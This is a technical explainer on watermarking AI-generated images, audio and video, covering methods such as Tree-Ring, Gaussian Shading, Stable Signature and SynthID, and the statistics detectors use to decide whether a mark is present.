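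$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon(x_t)$$

Here ᾱ is a preset number, close to 1 for a nearly clean image and close to 0 for almost pure noise. To go backwards, the detector uses *t*+1 in place of *t*−1, so it mixes in slightly more noise at each step. The recovery is approximate because the noise estimate changes a little between steps and the detector doesn't know the prompt, but Wen and colleagues found it accurate enough.

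The detector then compares the recovered Fourier values *y<sub>i</sub>* with the key values *k<sub>i</sub>* inside the disc *M*:

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in M}\lvert k_i-y_i\rvert^2$$

where σ² is the average squared size of the recovered values. A small η means a close match. For an unmarked picture the recovered values behave like Gaussian noise, so η follows a known distribution, and the detector can calculate how often an unmarked picture would match the key so well.

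Tree-Ring carries no payload, and a ringed block differs slightly from the noise the model normally starts from. Wen and colleagues reported a negligible effect on quality, but Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) found a larger one in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far one set of images differs statistically from another. On a set of prompts written for Stable Diffusion, the FID was 63.5 without a watermark and 68.7 with Tree-Ring.

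Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, hide a payload without changing the distribution of the noise. In the simplest form of their method, each number in the block carries one bit. The number is positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, and its size stays random. More generally, if a number carries *l* bits that spell the integer *i*, the software draws *u* at random between 0 and 1 and sets the number to

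$$z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u+i}{2^{l}}\right)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> turns a probability into the matching point on the bell curve. With one bit, *i* = 1 and *u* = 0.5, this gives Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.75), or about 0.67.

At one bit per number, the block holds 64 copies of a 256-bit payload. The software encrypts the copies before using them to set the signs, which hides the repetition and makes the bits look random. To read the payload, the detector recovers the noise, decrypts the signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. Even if a random 30% of the recovered signs were wrong, the vote would misread fewer than one bit in a thousand.

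Yang and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish a picture made this way from an ordinary one. The guarantee covers a single picture and extends to many only if each has its own encryption key. If a provider reuses the key and the payload, every picture starts from the same pattern of signs. When Gunn and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of ten prompts with a reused key and payload, the average perceptual difference between pictures of the same prompt fell from 0.757 to 0.650, and people could easily see the loss of variety.

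Gunn and colleagues add that the published code for Gaussian Shading appears to draw a new key for every picture in its quality tests, which would hide the problem. A large provider could hardly work that way, because the detector would have no way to pick the right key from millions. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), a follow-up from the group behind Gaussian Shading, acknowledges that managing so many keys is difficult and keeps the noise Gaussian with one fixed key.

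Gunn and colleagues propose a watermark that also works with one key. It too sets only the signs of the noise, but it takes them from a pseudorandom error-correcting code, a kind of code also used in an undetectable text watermark. Roughly, the key is a secret list of small groups of positions, with three positions per group in most of their experiments. For each picture, the software draws new random signs such that the signs in nearly every group multiply to a positive number. To someone without the list, the signs look random.

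The detector recovers the noise and counts the groups whose signs still multiply to a positive number. By chance, 50% of groups would. If the detector recovered 20% of the signs wrongly, the share would be about 61%, which is easy to tell from 50% over enough groups. Larger groups would make the pattern harder for outsiders to find, but errors would weaken the signal more. With five signs to a group, the same 20% error rate would reduce the share to about 54%.

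With this watermark the FID was 63.7, almost the same as without one. Gunn and colleagues also trained a neural network on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unwatermarked images. On new images it did no better than guessing, although it learned to recognise every other watermark in the comparison. The watermark can carry 512 bits robustly, and up to 2,500 if the image is not attacked. But Gunn and colleagues did not use the parameters that the proof of undetectability requires in their experiments, and they advise against the scheme where undetectability is critical.

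*Reject and Report* (November 2026), a follow-up, keeps the watermark in the signs of the numbers and puts a second signal in their sizes. The software generates a draft picture, summarises its content in a short code and writes that code into the sizes, then generates the picture it releases. If someone later transfers the mark to different content, the code should no longer match that content.

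Most published tests of these marks use versions of Stable Diffusion, so they are weaker evidence about the larger models that companies sell today. Newer flow-based models also turn Gaussian noise into pictures, but by a more direct path. Gunn and colleagues think their watermark would also work with these models if someone can recover the starting noise accurately enough.

### A signature in the image decoder

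A provider that controls the starting noise can mark everything its own service generates, but it loses that control when it publishes the model for others to run. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that a user could disable the post-hoc watermark in the open-source version of Stable Diffusion by commenting out one line of code. Their own method changes the weights of the image decoder so that every picture it produces carries the mark.

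Training has two phases. In the first, an encoder learns to hide messages in ordinary images while an extractor learns to read them after random edits such as cropping and compression. The encoder is then no longer needed. In the second phase, the extractor stays fixed and the provider chooses a signature of 48 bits. Software adjusts the image decoder until the extractor reads that signature in its pictures, by minimising

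$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_m+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

The first term measures errors in the signature. The second measures the visible difference from the picture the original decoder would have made, and λ weights this difference. The second phase uses fewer than 500 images and takes about a minute on one GPU.

To detect the watermark, a provider only has to run the extractor once and count the matching bits. Fewer than one in a million unmarked pictures would match at least 41 of the 48 bits by chance. The provider can also give each customer a decoder with a different signature. Fernandez and colleagues tuned 1,000 such decoders and estimated by extrapolation that, with 100,000 customers, an unedited picture would be traced to the right one 98% of the time.

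Although the method changes a model's weights, it is an output watermark, because the extractor uses only the pictures. Its main limitation is that every picture from a given decoder carries the same signature, so a provider who wanted to record the time or the user in each picture would have to tune a new decoder every time. The mark also depends on the decoder alone, so someone who has the weights could replace the decoder with an unmarked one.

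Studies disagree on whether the signature affects image quality. Fernandez and colleagues found that it did not change the FID of their own model. Gunn and colleagues found that it raised the FID of Stable Diffusion from 63.5 to 70.1, the highest of the nine watermarks they tested on the same prompts. The effect may depend on the model and on how carefully the decoder is tuned.

### Image models that write tokens

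Some image models work like language models. A tokenizer divides a picture into small patches and replaces each with a token, the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The model learns to predict these tokens one after another, and a detokenizer turns its predictions into pixels. Since the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, a provider can bias the choice with a green list, as in text.

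Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, were the first to do this. They found a problem that hardly exists for text. A detector has only the pixels, so it must convert them back into tokens, which often differ from those the model generated. In 1,000 text passages, 99.5% of the tokens matched, compared with only 66% in 1,000 unedited images. The image figure fell to 31% after strong JPEG compression and to 1% after a crop.

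The loss matters more when the previous token seeds the green list, because both tokens have to match. If mismatches were independent, only about 44% of the pairs (0.66²) would survive even in an unedited picture. Jovanović and colleagues therefore also tried one fixed green list for the whole picture. Outsiders can work out a fixed list more easily in text than in images, where they don't have the tokenizer and can't see the tokens.

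The main remedy is to train the detokenizer and a copy of the tokenizer together until the copy can recover the original tokens even after moderate edits. Only the detector uses the copy, so the image model needs no retraining. A second watermark, added after the image is generated, carries a different message in each quarter of the picture. If someone flips the picture, the messages appear in the wrong places, and the detector can flip it back before counting green tokens. In one example, the probability of getting so many green tokens by chance was 5 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. It rose to 0.66 after a flip and returned to its original value once the detector undid the flip.

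*ClusterMark* (2025) builds on this idea by grouping similar tokens together, so that the signal survives when the detector mistakes one token for a similar one. *UniMark* (2026) extends the idea by adding a payload and covering models that generate a coarse picture first and then finer versions of it.

Unlike the other image methods, token marks can be combined across text and images. A model that generates both can use green lists for both, and a detector can add up the green tokens in a whole post. The marks in a short caption and a badly compressed picture might each be too weak to detect alone but strong enough together.

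### A choice among finished pictures

All the methods so far need access to the inside of the model. A company that builds its product on someone else's image service can usually only send a prompt and receive a picture. In November 2026, Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, published a watermark for this situation. It works as follows:

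1. The software requests several pictures, say eight, for the same prompt.
2. An encoder network describes the content of each picture as a list of numbers, and a hash function shortens the list to a code. Pictures with similar content tend to get the same code.
3. The secret key assigns each code a number *r* between 0 and 1.
4. The software finds the code with the largest value of *r*<sup>1/*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of pictures with that code, and returns one of those pictures at random.

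This is Aaronson's rule for text, with counts of pictures in place of token probabilities. Suppose four of the eight pictures share a code whose secret number *r* is 0.40, three share a code with *r* = 0.55, and the last has a code with *r* = 0.70. Raising each *r* to the power 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of pictures that share the code, gives 0.80, 0.82 and 0.70, so the software returns one of the three pictures that share the second code. Averaged over keys, the user is equally likely to see any of the eight pictures, so the watermark leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged. A detector uses the encoder and the key to compute a picture's code and check whether its secret number is high, and doesn't need the image model.

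The signal depends on variety in content. If all eight pictures show nearly the same scene, they get the same code and the key has nothing to choose between. Yossef and colleagues measure this variety as semantic entropy:

$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\log\Pr\bigl[d(X,X')\le\varepsilon\bigr]$$

where *X* and *X′* are two independent pictures for the same prompt, *d* is the distance between their descriptions and ε is the distance below which they count as alike. Ordinary encoders were a poor choice, since their designers wanted them to treat two pictures of a flooded station as the same thing. With the popular encoder CLIP, 99.9% of same-prompt pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.1 counted as alike. Yossef and colleagues trained their own encoder to separate such pairs while giving edited copies of one picture similar descriptions, and the share fell to 26%.

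Even a perfect encoder would leave a hard limit on detection from a single picture:

$$\text{TPR}\le N\cdot\text{FPR}$$

where *N* is the number of candidates. The reason is simple. The released picture can trigger the detector only if at least one of the *N* candidates would have done so, and each candidate is an ordinary, unaltered output of the model. With 32 candidates and an FPR of 0.1%, the detector can therefore find at most 3.2% of marked pictures. It could not settle a dispute over one picture of a flood.

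The method is more accurate when it tests several pictures from one source together. With 32 candidates, the area under the ROC curve was 0.920 for one picture and 1.000 for ten. Yossef and colleagues also tested the method on OpenAI's closed GPT Image service with eight candidates, where the area was 0.815 for single pictures and 0.978 for sets of five. They suggest using it to check all the images on a social-media profile, for example.

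The watermark had little effect on the pictures, even with a fixed key. The FID between marked and unmarked sets was 4.75 to 5.22, compared with 4.64 between two unmarked sets, 5.42 for Gaussian Shading and 5.61 for Tree-Ring. Variety among pictures for one prompt fell by at most 1.2%, against 9.1% for Gaussian Shading, which supports the earlier finding by Gunn and colleagues. The method needs more computation, because the strongest version generates 32 complete pictures and keeps one.

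### SynthID-Image and marks on the finished picture

The post-hoc encoder of SynthID-Image is the furthest removed from the image model, because it works on any finished picture. For detection, Gowal and colleagues use a variant of their payload formula in which *g* answers only whether a mark is present:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\bigl[\ell\bigl(g(\tau(f(x))),+1\bigr)+\ell\bigl(g(\tau(x)),-1\bigr)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\bigl(x,f(x)\bigr)\le\epsilon$$

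The encoder *f* marks a picture *x*, and software applies a random edit τ to both the marked picture and the original. The detector *g* should output +1 for the edited marked picture and −1 for the edited original. As before, ℓ measures the mistakes and ε limits the visible change. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the mistakes, so the encoder learns marks that survive the edits and the detector learns to find them.

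Without the random edits, the encoder could rely on faint pixel patterns that the first round of compression would erase. The second term penalises false positives. After training, Google sets the detector's threshold separately to reach a chosen false positive rate. This step also corrects for a simplification in the formula, which assumes that marked and unmarked pictures are of the same kind. In practice, the marked ones come from AI models and the unmarked ones are often photographs.

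The formula uses the average over edits rather than the worst edit. Gowal and colleagues describe training for the worst case as largely unsolved, and they trained for it only in settings where an attacker has limited information and computing power.

Google relies on people to judge whether a watermark visibly changes an image, because automatic measures proved unreliable. During development, team members compared the marked and original pictures side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The target was a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Outside raters looked for flaws in one picture at a time, which is closer to what users experience. Black-and-white images were among the hardest to mark invisibly.

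### Why Google marks pictures after generation

Gowal and colleagues give several reasons for this design. The most important is that one watermark can cover every model. An in-generation watermark depends on the model's architecture and often its version, so a company with many models would need many detectors. The payload of a post-hoc watermark can record which model made the picture. Engineers can also update the watermark or switch it off without changing any generator, and they can measure its effect more easily because they have the same picture with and without it.

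The second main reason is the computation needed for detection, since detectors will run far more often than encoders. To check each picture for a starting-noise mark, Google would have to run a diffusion model backwards, which took 50 steps in the tests by Gunn and colleagues. If the picture might have come from any of ten models, the detector might have to do this ten times.

Gowal and colleagues also acknowledge that a post-hoc mark always changes the picture to some extent and needs extra computation for every picture. The best in-generation marks, by contrast, do not reduce quality, even in theory. Google aims to keep the delay added by watermarking to a single-digit percentage of generation time. This is hardest for images, because the encoder can start only when the picture is complete.

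| Entry point | Access needed to add the mark | Effect on outputs | Cost of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Control of the model's noise | Different composition; some schemes reduce variety | High: run the model backwards |
| Image decoder | The decoder's weights | Small pixel changes; one signature for all pictures | Low: one pass of an extractor |
| Token sampling | The model's token probabilities | Different choice of tokens | Moderate: recover the tokens, sometimes after undoing flips or crops |
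| Choice among samples | Only the ability to request pictures | None on average over keys | Low per picture, but reliable only for sets of pictures |
| Post-hoc encoder | Only the finished picture | Small pixel changes | Low: one pass of the detector |

Supporters of in-generation marks can argue that they offer better quality and security. Gunn and colleagues observe that a post-hoc mark cannot be undetectable in the cryptographic sense without further assumptions, because anyone with the original can tell that the marked version differs. According to Jovanović and colleagues, marks that change the content of a picture often survive deliberate attempts to remove them better than marks on its pixels. Marks that change the content can also come with a mathematical guarantee on false positives, while a neural detector's output has to be measured on large sets of images.

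Gowal and colleagues at Google warn that in-generation marks may reduce the variety of a model's pictures, and cite Gunn and colleagues. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the cited evidence concerns older schemes with a fixed key, and the pseudorandom code in the same paper preserved variety. Google's arguments about the computation needed for detection and the number of models are stronger, and later events support them. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the public SynthID detector now covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Companies that keep their models secret from one another could hardly share a mark that depended on each model's internals.

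A post-hoc mark suits a company that runs many models and expects billions of checks. A pseudorandom code suits a service that has one diffusion model, cares most about quality and checks few images. Neither helps much once a company publishes its model's weights. A signature in the image decoder is then the better option, though it isn't secure.

### Audio

SynthID also marks the output of Lyria, Google's music generator. According to Google DeepMind, the software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then adds the watermark to the chart and converts the result back into a wave. Working on the chart lets the encoder place the mark where listeners won't notice it. For example, a loud note can mask a faint change at a nearby pitch. The system was still in use in September 2026, when PPC Land reported that every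 track from the new Lyria 3.5 carries an inaudible mark.

Audio can also be watermarked during generation, largely with the same ideas as images. Many speech models generate tokens that a codec turns into sound, so *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) uses a key to bias the choice of tokens. The detector has to turn the sound back into tokens, and some of these differ from the originals even if nobody has edited the recording. *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (2025) uses the key to choose among clusters of tokens instead of single tokens. Like SynthID-Text, it leaves a token unmarked when the preceding context has occurred before.

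Other speech generators first produce a spectrogram and then pass it to a vocoder, a network that turns it into sound. *MelShield* (2026) adds a faint keyed pattern to the spectrogram before it reaches the vocoder, which doesn't need retraining. But its detector compares the recording with a stored copy of the spectrogram, so the provider has to keep a record of every clip, much as with fingerprinting.

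### Video, frame by frame and in segments

The simplest way to watermark a video is to watermark each frame. In 2024 Google extended SynthID to its video generator Veo by embedding a watermark in the pixels of every frame, using a technique derived from the image system (Google DeepMind, 2024). A short clip cut from a longer video still carries the mark in every frame. The soundtrack has a separate watermark.

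One minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, so marking every frame is a lot of work. Marking only some of them is less work, but *Pixel Seal* (2025) explains that video compression then damages the mark more easily, and a detector has to search through many unmarked frames. Copying the mark from one frame to the next few is fast, but it can leave faint ghost images when something in the scene moves.

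*Pixel Seal* uses the similarity of neighbouring frames differently. Its encoder analyses a picture's content and then works out a mark to suit it. For video, it averages this analysis over several neighbouring frames, so it does the computationally heavy part less often. In tests this was much faster than marking every frame separately, with no loss of quality or robustness. The method also works with an encoder trained only on still images.

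When a watermark is spread along a recording, a detector can check individual segments as well as the whole file. Google lets users upload a video of up to 90 seconds to the Gemini app, which checks the picture and the sound separately. For a 90-second video, the app might report a SynthID mark in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the visuals. That result would fit a real recording with ten seconds of synthetic speech inserted. A single score for the whole file could miss the insertion, because the 80 unmarked seconds would dilute the signal.

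Shorter segments give more precise locations but weaker evidence. As in text, the detection score should grow with the square root of the length, according to *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, so a ten-second segment of a fully marked 90-second recording would score only a third as high as the whole.

If every frame carries the same mark, the detector can find unmarked passages but cannot detect reordering of the marked ones. *SPDMark* (2025) therefore gives each frame its own message. It marks video during generation by making small, key-dependent changes to the weights of a video diffusion model, which adds almost no time. The detector reads a message from each frame and finds the best overall match between these messages and the original sequence. If someone has removed two seconds or swapped two scenes, the matched messages have a gap or run out of order, which shows where the edit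 took place.

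## How does a detector decide that a watermark is present?

Every scheme described so far gives the detector a score, such as a count of green tokens, a distance between recovered noise and a key, or a count of matching payload bits. Unmarked items also produce scores, and some of these resemble the scores of marked items by chance, so the detector needs a rule for how strong a score must be before it reports a watermark.

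### Scores, thresholds and p-values

Statisticians treat detection as a test between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, *H*<sub>0</sub>, is that the item is not watermarked, and the alternative, *H*<sub>1</sub>, is that it is. The detector computes a score and rejects *H*<sub>0</sub> if the score reaches a threshold. "Not watermarked" here means not watermarked with this key (*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, 2025), so a picture with another company's mark falls under *H*<sub>0</sub>.

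A p-value puts different scores on one scale. It is the probability that an unmarked item would score at least as high as the item in question. The z-score for green-list text converts directly to a p-value, so a *z* of 4 becomes about 0.00003. A detector that reports a mark only when the p-value is at most 0.001 has an FPR of at most 0.1%, provided the p-values are accurate.

A higher threshold reduces false positives but also misses more marked items. Researchers often summarise this trade-off by the area under the ROC curve, which covers all possible thresholds. Gowal and colleagues found this measure too insensitive, because they need a false positive rate (FPR) far below 1% and nearly all of the curve covers higher rates. A detector could miss every marked item at any FPR below 0.1% and still have an area of 0.999.

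Online platforms need such low false positive rates because they handle so many images. Fernandez and colleagues, who developed the Stable Signature, cite a classifier that found half of AI-generated images at a false positive rate of about 1%. A platform that used this classifier on a billion images a day would wrongly flag about ten million of them.

### Matching a payload

The Stable Signature's detector counts how many of the 48 bits it reads from a picture match the provider's signature. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like fair coins, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. With a threshold of 41 matches,

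$$\text{FPR}=\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i}\approx 3.1\times10^{-7}$$

or about 3.1 in 10 million. A threshold of 40 would raise the rate to about 1.7 in a million.

This figure is for one known payload. Suppose the provider has given a million customers a signature each and compares the picture with all of them. Each comparison is another chance of a false match, so an unmarked picture now has an expected 0.31 false matches, and the chance of at least one is about 27%. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. With *N* payloads, the overall FPR is

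$$1-(1-\text{FPR})^N\approx N\cdot\text{FPR}$$

where the approximation holds as long as the product is small.

The remedy is a higher threshold, which is harder to meet with a short payload. The table gives the number of matching bits required to keep the overall FPR at or below one in a million, assuming the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Payload length | One known payload | A million registered payloads |
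|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Impossible | Impossible |
| 32 bits | 30 | Impossible |
| 48 bits | 41 | 47 |
| 100 bits | 74 | 85 |
| 256 bits | 167 | 184 |

Sixteen bits are too few because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries. With a million customers, the detector can tolerate only one wrong bit out of 48, but 72 out of 256.

Fernandez and colleagues measured how many marked pictures a stricter threshold misses. With 100,000 customers, they traced 98% of unedited pictures, but only 40% after a crop, a brightness change and compression. They never attributed a picture to the wrong customer, because a threshold high enough to exclude unmarked pictures also makes false accusations unlikely.

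### Why decoder bits are not fair coins

The calculation above assumes that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a neural network's output need not meet these conditions. When Fernandez and colleagues ran their decoder on unmarked pictures, the bits were correlated, and one of them came out as 1 about 95% of the time. If the provider's signature has a 1 in that position, nearly every unmarked picture matches it there.

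A small bias in how often the bits of unmarked pictures match the watermark can greatly increase false detections. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2024) considers a 100-bit watermark with a threshold of 70 matches. If each bit of an unmarked picture matches with a probability of 0.5, about 4 pictures in 100,000 reach the threshold. If the probability is 0.6, about 2,500 do.

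Fernandez and colleagues reduced the problem by whitening, a final step that centres the decoder's outputs and removes the correlations between them. After whitening, the most lopsided bit was 1 in 68% of pictures, compared with 52% in a simulation of fair coins. In a check on 1.4 million photographs, the measured false positive rate closely followed the formula. *LaWa* (2024), which describes another 48-bit image watermark, reports a similar check on a million photographs. The measured rate was below the theoretical one for every threshold above 33.

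These checks averaged the FPR over 10 and 100 payloads, so they might not reveal a much higher FPR for a particular payload. If a provider draws its payload at random, as *VideoMarkBench* (2025) assumes, each payload bit has a 50% chance of matching the decoder's output, however biased the decoder is. The formula is therefore correct for any decoder on average over all payloads. But a provider usually draws one payload and keeps it, and if that payload resembles the decoder's usual output, the FPR could be far higher.

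Decoders also differ in how well they match the theory. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tested WavMark, an audio watermark that hides 32 bits in a second of sound, on 10,000 unmarked samples and concluded that the theoretical guarantee does not hold for it in practice. But *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) found that Pixel Seal's matches on unmarked images closely followed the fair-coin distribution. The highest match in some 17,000 comparisons was 158 of 256 bits, against a threshold of 167.

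### Calibration on held-out examples

*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* describes a mathematically certifiable p-value as the most important feature of presence-only watermarking. Gowal and colleagues give up this certification for SynthID-Image because they don't trust the assumptions behind it to hold for a neural decoder. They instead use conformal p-values, which compare an item's score with the scores of real examples.

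Google sets aside *n* unmarked images that played no part in training and computes the detection score *s* for each. For a new image *x*, the p-value is

$$p_0(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where # counts the unmarked examples *x<sub>i</sub>* that score at least as high as *x*. With 9,999 examples, of which four score at least as high, the p-value is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. At an FPR limit of 0.1%, the detector would report a mark.

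The formula does not assume that the scores follow any particular distribution. If *x* is unmarked and comes from the same population as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top 0.1% is therefore at most 0.1%.

The method needs a lot of data, because with *n* unmarked examples the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). A detector would need 999,999 examples to reach a p-value of one in a million, whereas the payload formula can give that value without any. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), the source of Google's method, also shows that the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of examples. Someone with an unlucky set may get too many false positives every time they use it. The paper offers stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share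 of possible sets, but they make detection somewhat less sensitive.

*Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) shows how much chance can affect the FPR when thresholds are set on a small number of images. It used 100 unmarked images to set thresholds for an FPR of 1%, then applied them to 500 new unmarked images. The FPR was 1.7% for Tree-Ring and 3.4% for a watermark based on a pseudorandom code, but about 1% for two other schemes.

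Proving that a finished detector has a low FPR also takes many examples. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no false positives when they ran AudioSeal, an audio watermark, on 46 unmarked clips, but that result is compatible with an FPR of up to 7.7%. To establish a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, they would have needed 3,688 independent clips with no false positives. Edited copies of the same clip are not independent, because they tend to give the same result.

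The examples must also resemble the images the detector will be used on. Ordinary photographs are a poor guide to how logos or pixel art will score, and compression can shift the scores of unmarked images too. In deployment, there is no record of which edits an image has had, so Gowal and colleagues insist on one threshold for all edits and criticise tests that set a new one for each. They can add edited copies to the calibration set. In theory this weakens the guarantee to twice the chosen FPR, though they report never seeing this happen. If new kinds of images later cause problems, Google can change the calibration set without retraining the network.

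Google can also calibrate in the other direction, with a set of marked images. A second p-value, *p*<sub>1</sub>, then measures how unusual a score would be for a marked image:

$$p_1(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(x_i^{\text{marked}})\le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

With both values, the detector can abstain. Suppose Google accepts an FPR of 0.1% and is willing to call 5% of marked images unmarked. The detector reports a mark if *p*<sub>0</sub> is at most 0.001 and *p*<sub>1</sub> is above 0.05, and reports no mark if *p*<sub>0</sub> is above 0.001 and *p*<sub>1</sub> is at most 0.05. A badly compressed picture might have a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 0.02 and a *p*<sub>1</sub> of 0.08. Its score would be high for an unmarked picture and low for a marked one, but not unusual enough to exclude either, so the detector would give no answer. Abstaining keeps both error rates within these limits, but the detector has to abstain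 more often when the scores of marked and unmarked images overlap more.

### When marked items are rare

A p-value of 0.001 does not mean that the item has a 99.9% chance of being marked. That chance also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that carry the mark. Suppose a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.1% checks 100 million items:

| Share of items marked | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly reported | Positives that are correct |
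|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,750,000 | 95,000 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 99,900 | 49% |

Both rows use the same detector. When marked items are rare, even a small error rate on the many unmarked items produces as many false positives as true positives.

Raising the TPR would hardly increase the share of positives that are correct. Even with a perfect TPR, that share would be only 50% in the second row. Reducing the FPR to one in a million, at the same TPR, would leave about 100 false positives and raise the share to 99.9%.

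Overall accuracy hides the problem, because in the second row the detector classifies 99.9% of items correctly, but so would one that never reported a mark. The acceptable FPR depends on what a platform or an examiner intends to do with a positive result.

### Detecting a mark and reading its payload

The payload test in the 48-bit example works only if the checker knows which payload to expect. Someone checking an unfamiliar picture may not know this, and must then use a separate detection score or read the payload from the picture. Tests by Gowal and colleagues support SynthID-Image's separation of detection from payload reading. Under the most severe combinations of edits, SynthID-O's detection score identified 98% of marked images at an FPR of 0.1%. Counting matching payload bits identified only 92%, even though the test supplied the right payload.

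Two measures describe how well a decoder reads payloads. Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits that it reads correctly, and code accuracy is the share of marked items for which it reads every bit correctly. For a payload *c* of *C* bits and a reading *ĉ*, averaged over marked items and edits,

$$\text{bit accuracy}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\mathbf{1}[\hat c_i=c_i]\right],\qquad \text{code accuracy}=\Pr[\hat c=c]$$

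where **1**[ ] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives a bit accuracy of 50%, so a figure such as 60% is close to failure.

A decoder can have high bit accuracy but low code accuracy. When Kazempourradi and colleagues compressed images carrying a fairly weak Pixel Seal mark, the decoder read 98.8% of the bits correctly and every image passed the test against its expected payload, but all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of the images. Such a mark can confirm a suspected source but is unreliable for looking up an unknown one.

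Accurate decoding matters most when the payload identifies a database record, because a single wrong bit would point to a different record or to none. TrustMark, an open-source image watermark from Adobe, is often used this way. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark FAQ* explains that if a platform strips the signed metadata from a picture, the identifier in the watermark can be used to retrieve a stored copy of the metadata.

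### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code reduces this risk by using some of the payload for redundancy. The encoder adds parity bits, computed from the data bits, so that any two valid codewords differ in many positions. Correcting up to five flipped bits, for example, requires any two codewords to differ in at least 11 positions. A reading with five errors is then still closer to the right codeword than to any other, so the decoder can recover that codeword.

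TrustMark embeds 100 bits, four of which record the version of the code. Adobe's *trustmark 0.2.2* lets the user choose how to divide the other 96 between data and error correction, using the BCH family of codes. Each additional flip that the code can correct leaves seven fewer bits for data. The last column of the table shows how often the decoder would recover the data if each of the 96 bits had an independent 4% chance of flipping.

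| Data bits | Parity bits | Flips corrected | Payload recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 21 | 3 | 46% |
| 68 | 28 | 4 | 66% |
| 61 | 35 | 5 | 81% |
| 40 | 56 | 8 | 99% |

The FAQ pairs a bit accuracy of 96% with an error-correcting code that can fix four flipped bits. At that accuracy, an image has about four flipped bits on average, and by this calculation a third of images would have more than the code can fix. The 40-bit version, the default in Adobe's software, still allows about a trillion identifiers, so many users would lose little by choosing it.

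A system with more raw bits can use more of them for redundancy. *InvisMark* (2024) describes an image watermark that uses 256 bits to carry a 128-bit identifier. The decoder recovered the whole identifier from every image under most of the edits tested, and from over 90% of images under the harshest ones.

*Error correcting code performance for watermark protection* (Darbon, Sankur and Maître) tested BCH codes on watermark channels and found that they stop being useful at high error rates. Once a quarter or more of the bits are wrong, simple repetition seems to be the last resort. Gaussian Shading, for example, embeds 64 copies of each bit, which uses up most of the available space.

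Error correction can also create false positives if a detector treats a successful correction as proof of a mark. Bits read from an unmarked picture may fall within a few flips of a valid codeword, and the decoder will correct them into an identifier that nobody embedded. For random bits, the chance of this is the number of flip patterns that the code can correct, divided by 2 to the power of the number of parity bits. This is about 0.2% with 35 parity bits and five correctable flips, and about 7% with 21 parity bits and three correctable flips. If decoding fails under one version of the code, Adobe's software tries the others, which gives an unmarked picture several chances to pass.

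Kazempourradi and colleagues measured the effect by running four variants of TrustMark on 85 unmarked images, each in its original form and after three ordinary edits. The decoder reported a valid codeword at least once for 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, depending on the variant. When they instead required 74 of the 100 bits to match the payload expected for each image, they found no false matches. A checker who doesn't know the expected payload can compare the image with the record that the identifier retrieves. The Content Authenticity Initiative recommends doing this with a fingerprint stored in the record, which would expose an identifier that belongs to a different image.

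## What must a watermark do to survive cropping?

Cropping removes the part of the watermark that lay outside the new frame. It also shifts the rest, so the pattern is no longer where the detector checks for it. Engineers call this shift a loss of synchronisation. A stronger watermark can make up for the missing signal, but not for the shift.

### How much evidence a crop leaves

Consider an idealised detector that adds up independent evidence from *N* small regions of a picture. In a marked picture, each region adds μ to the total on average, with a chance variation of σ. The total grows in proportion to *N*, but the chance variation grows only with √*N*, so the score in standard deviations is

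$$z=\frac{N\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{N}}=\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{N}$$

If a crop keeps a share *q* of the area, the score falls to √*q* times its old value. A picture that scored 8 standard deviations therefore scores 4 if a quarter of the area remains, and about 2.5 if a tenth remains.

At an FPR of 0.1%, the detector's threshold is about 3.1. Scores vary by about one standard deviation around their expected value, so a crop with an expected score of 4 passes about 82% of the time. At an FPR of one in a million, the threshold is about 4.8 and the same crop passes only 23% of the time. Real pictures hold more signal in textured areas, so a crop that keeps mostly sky loses a larger share of the signal than of the area.

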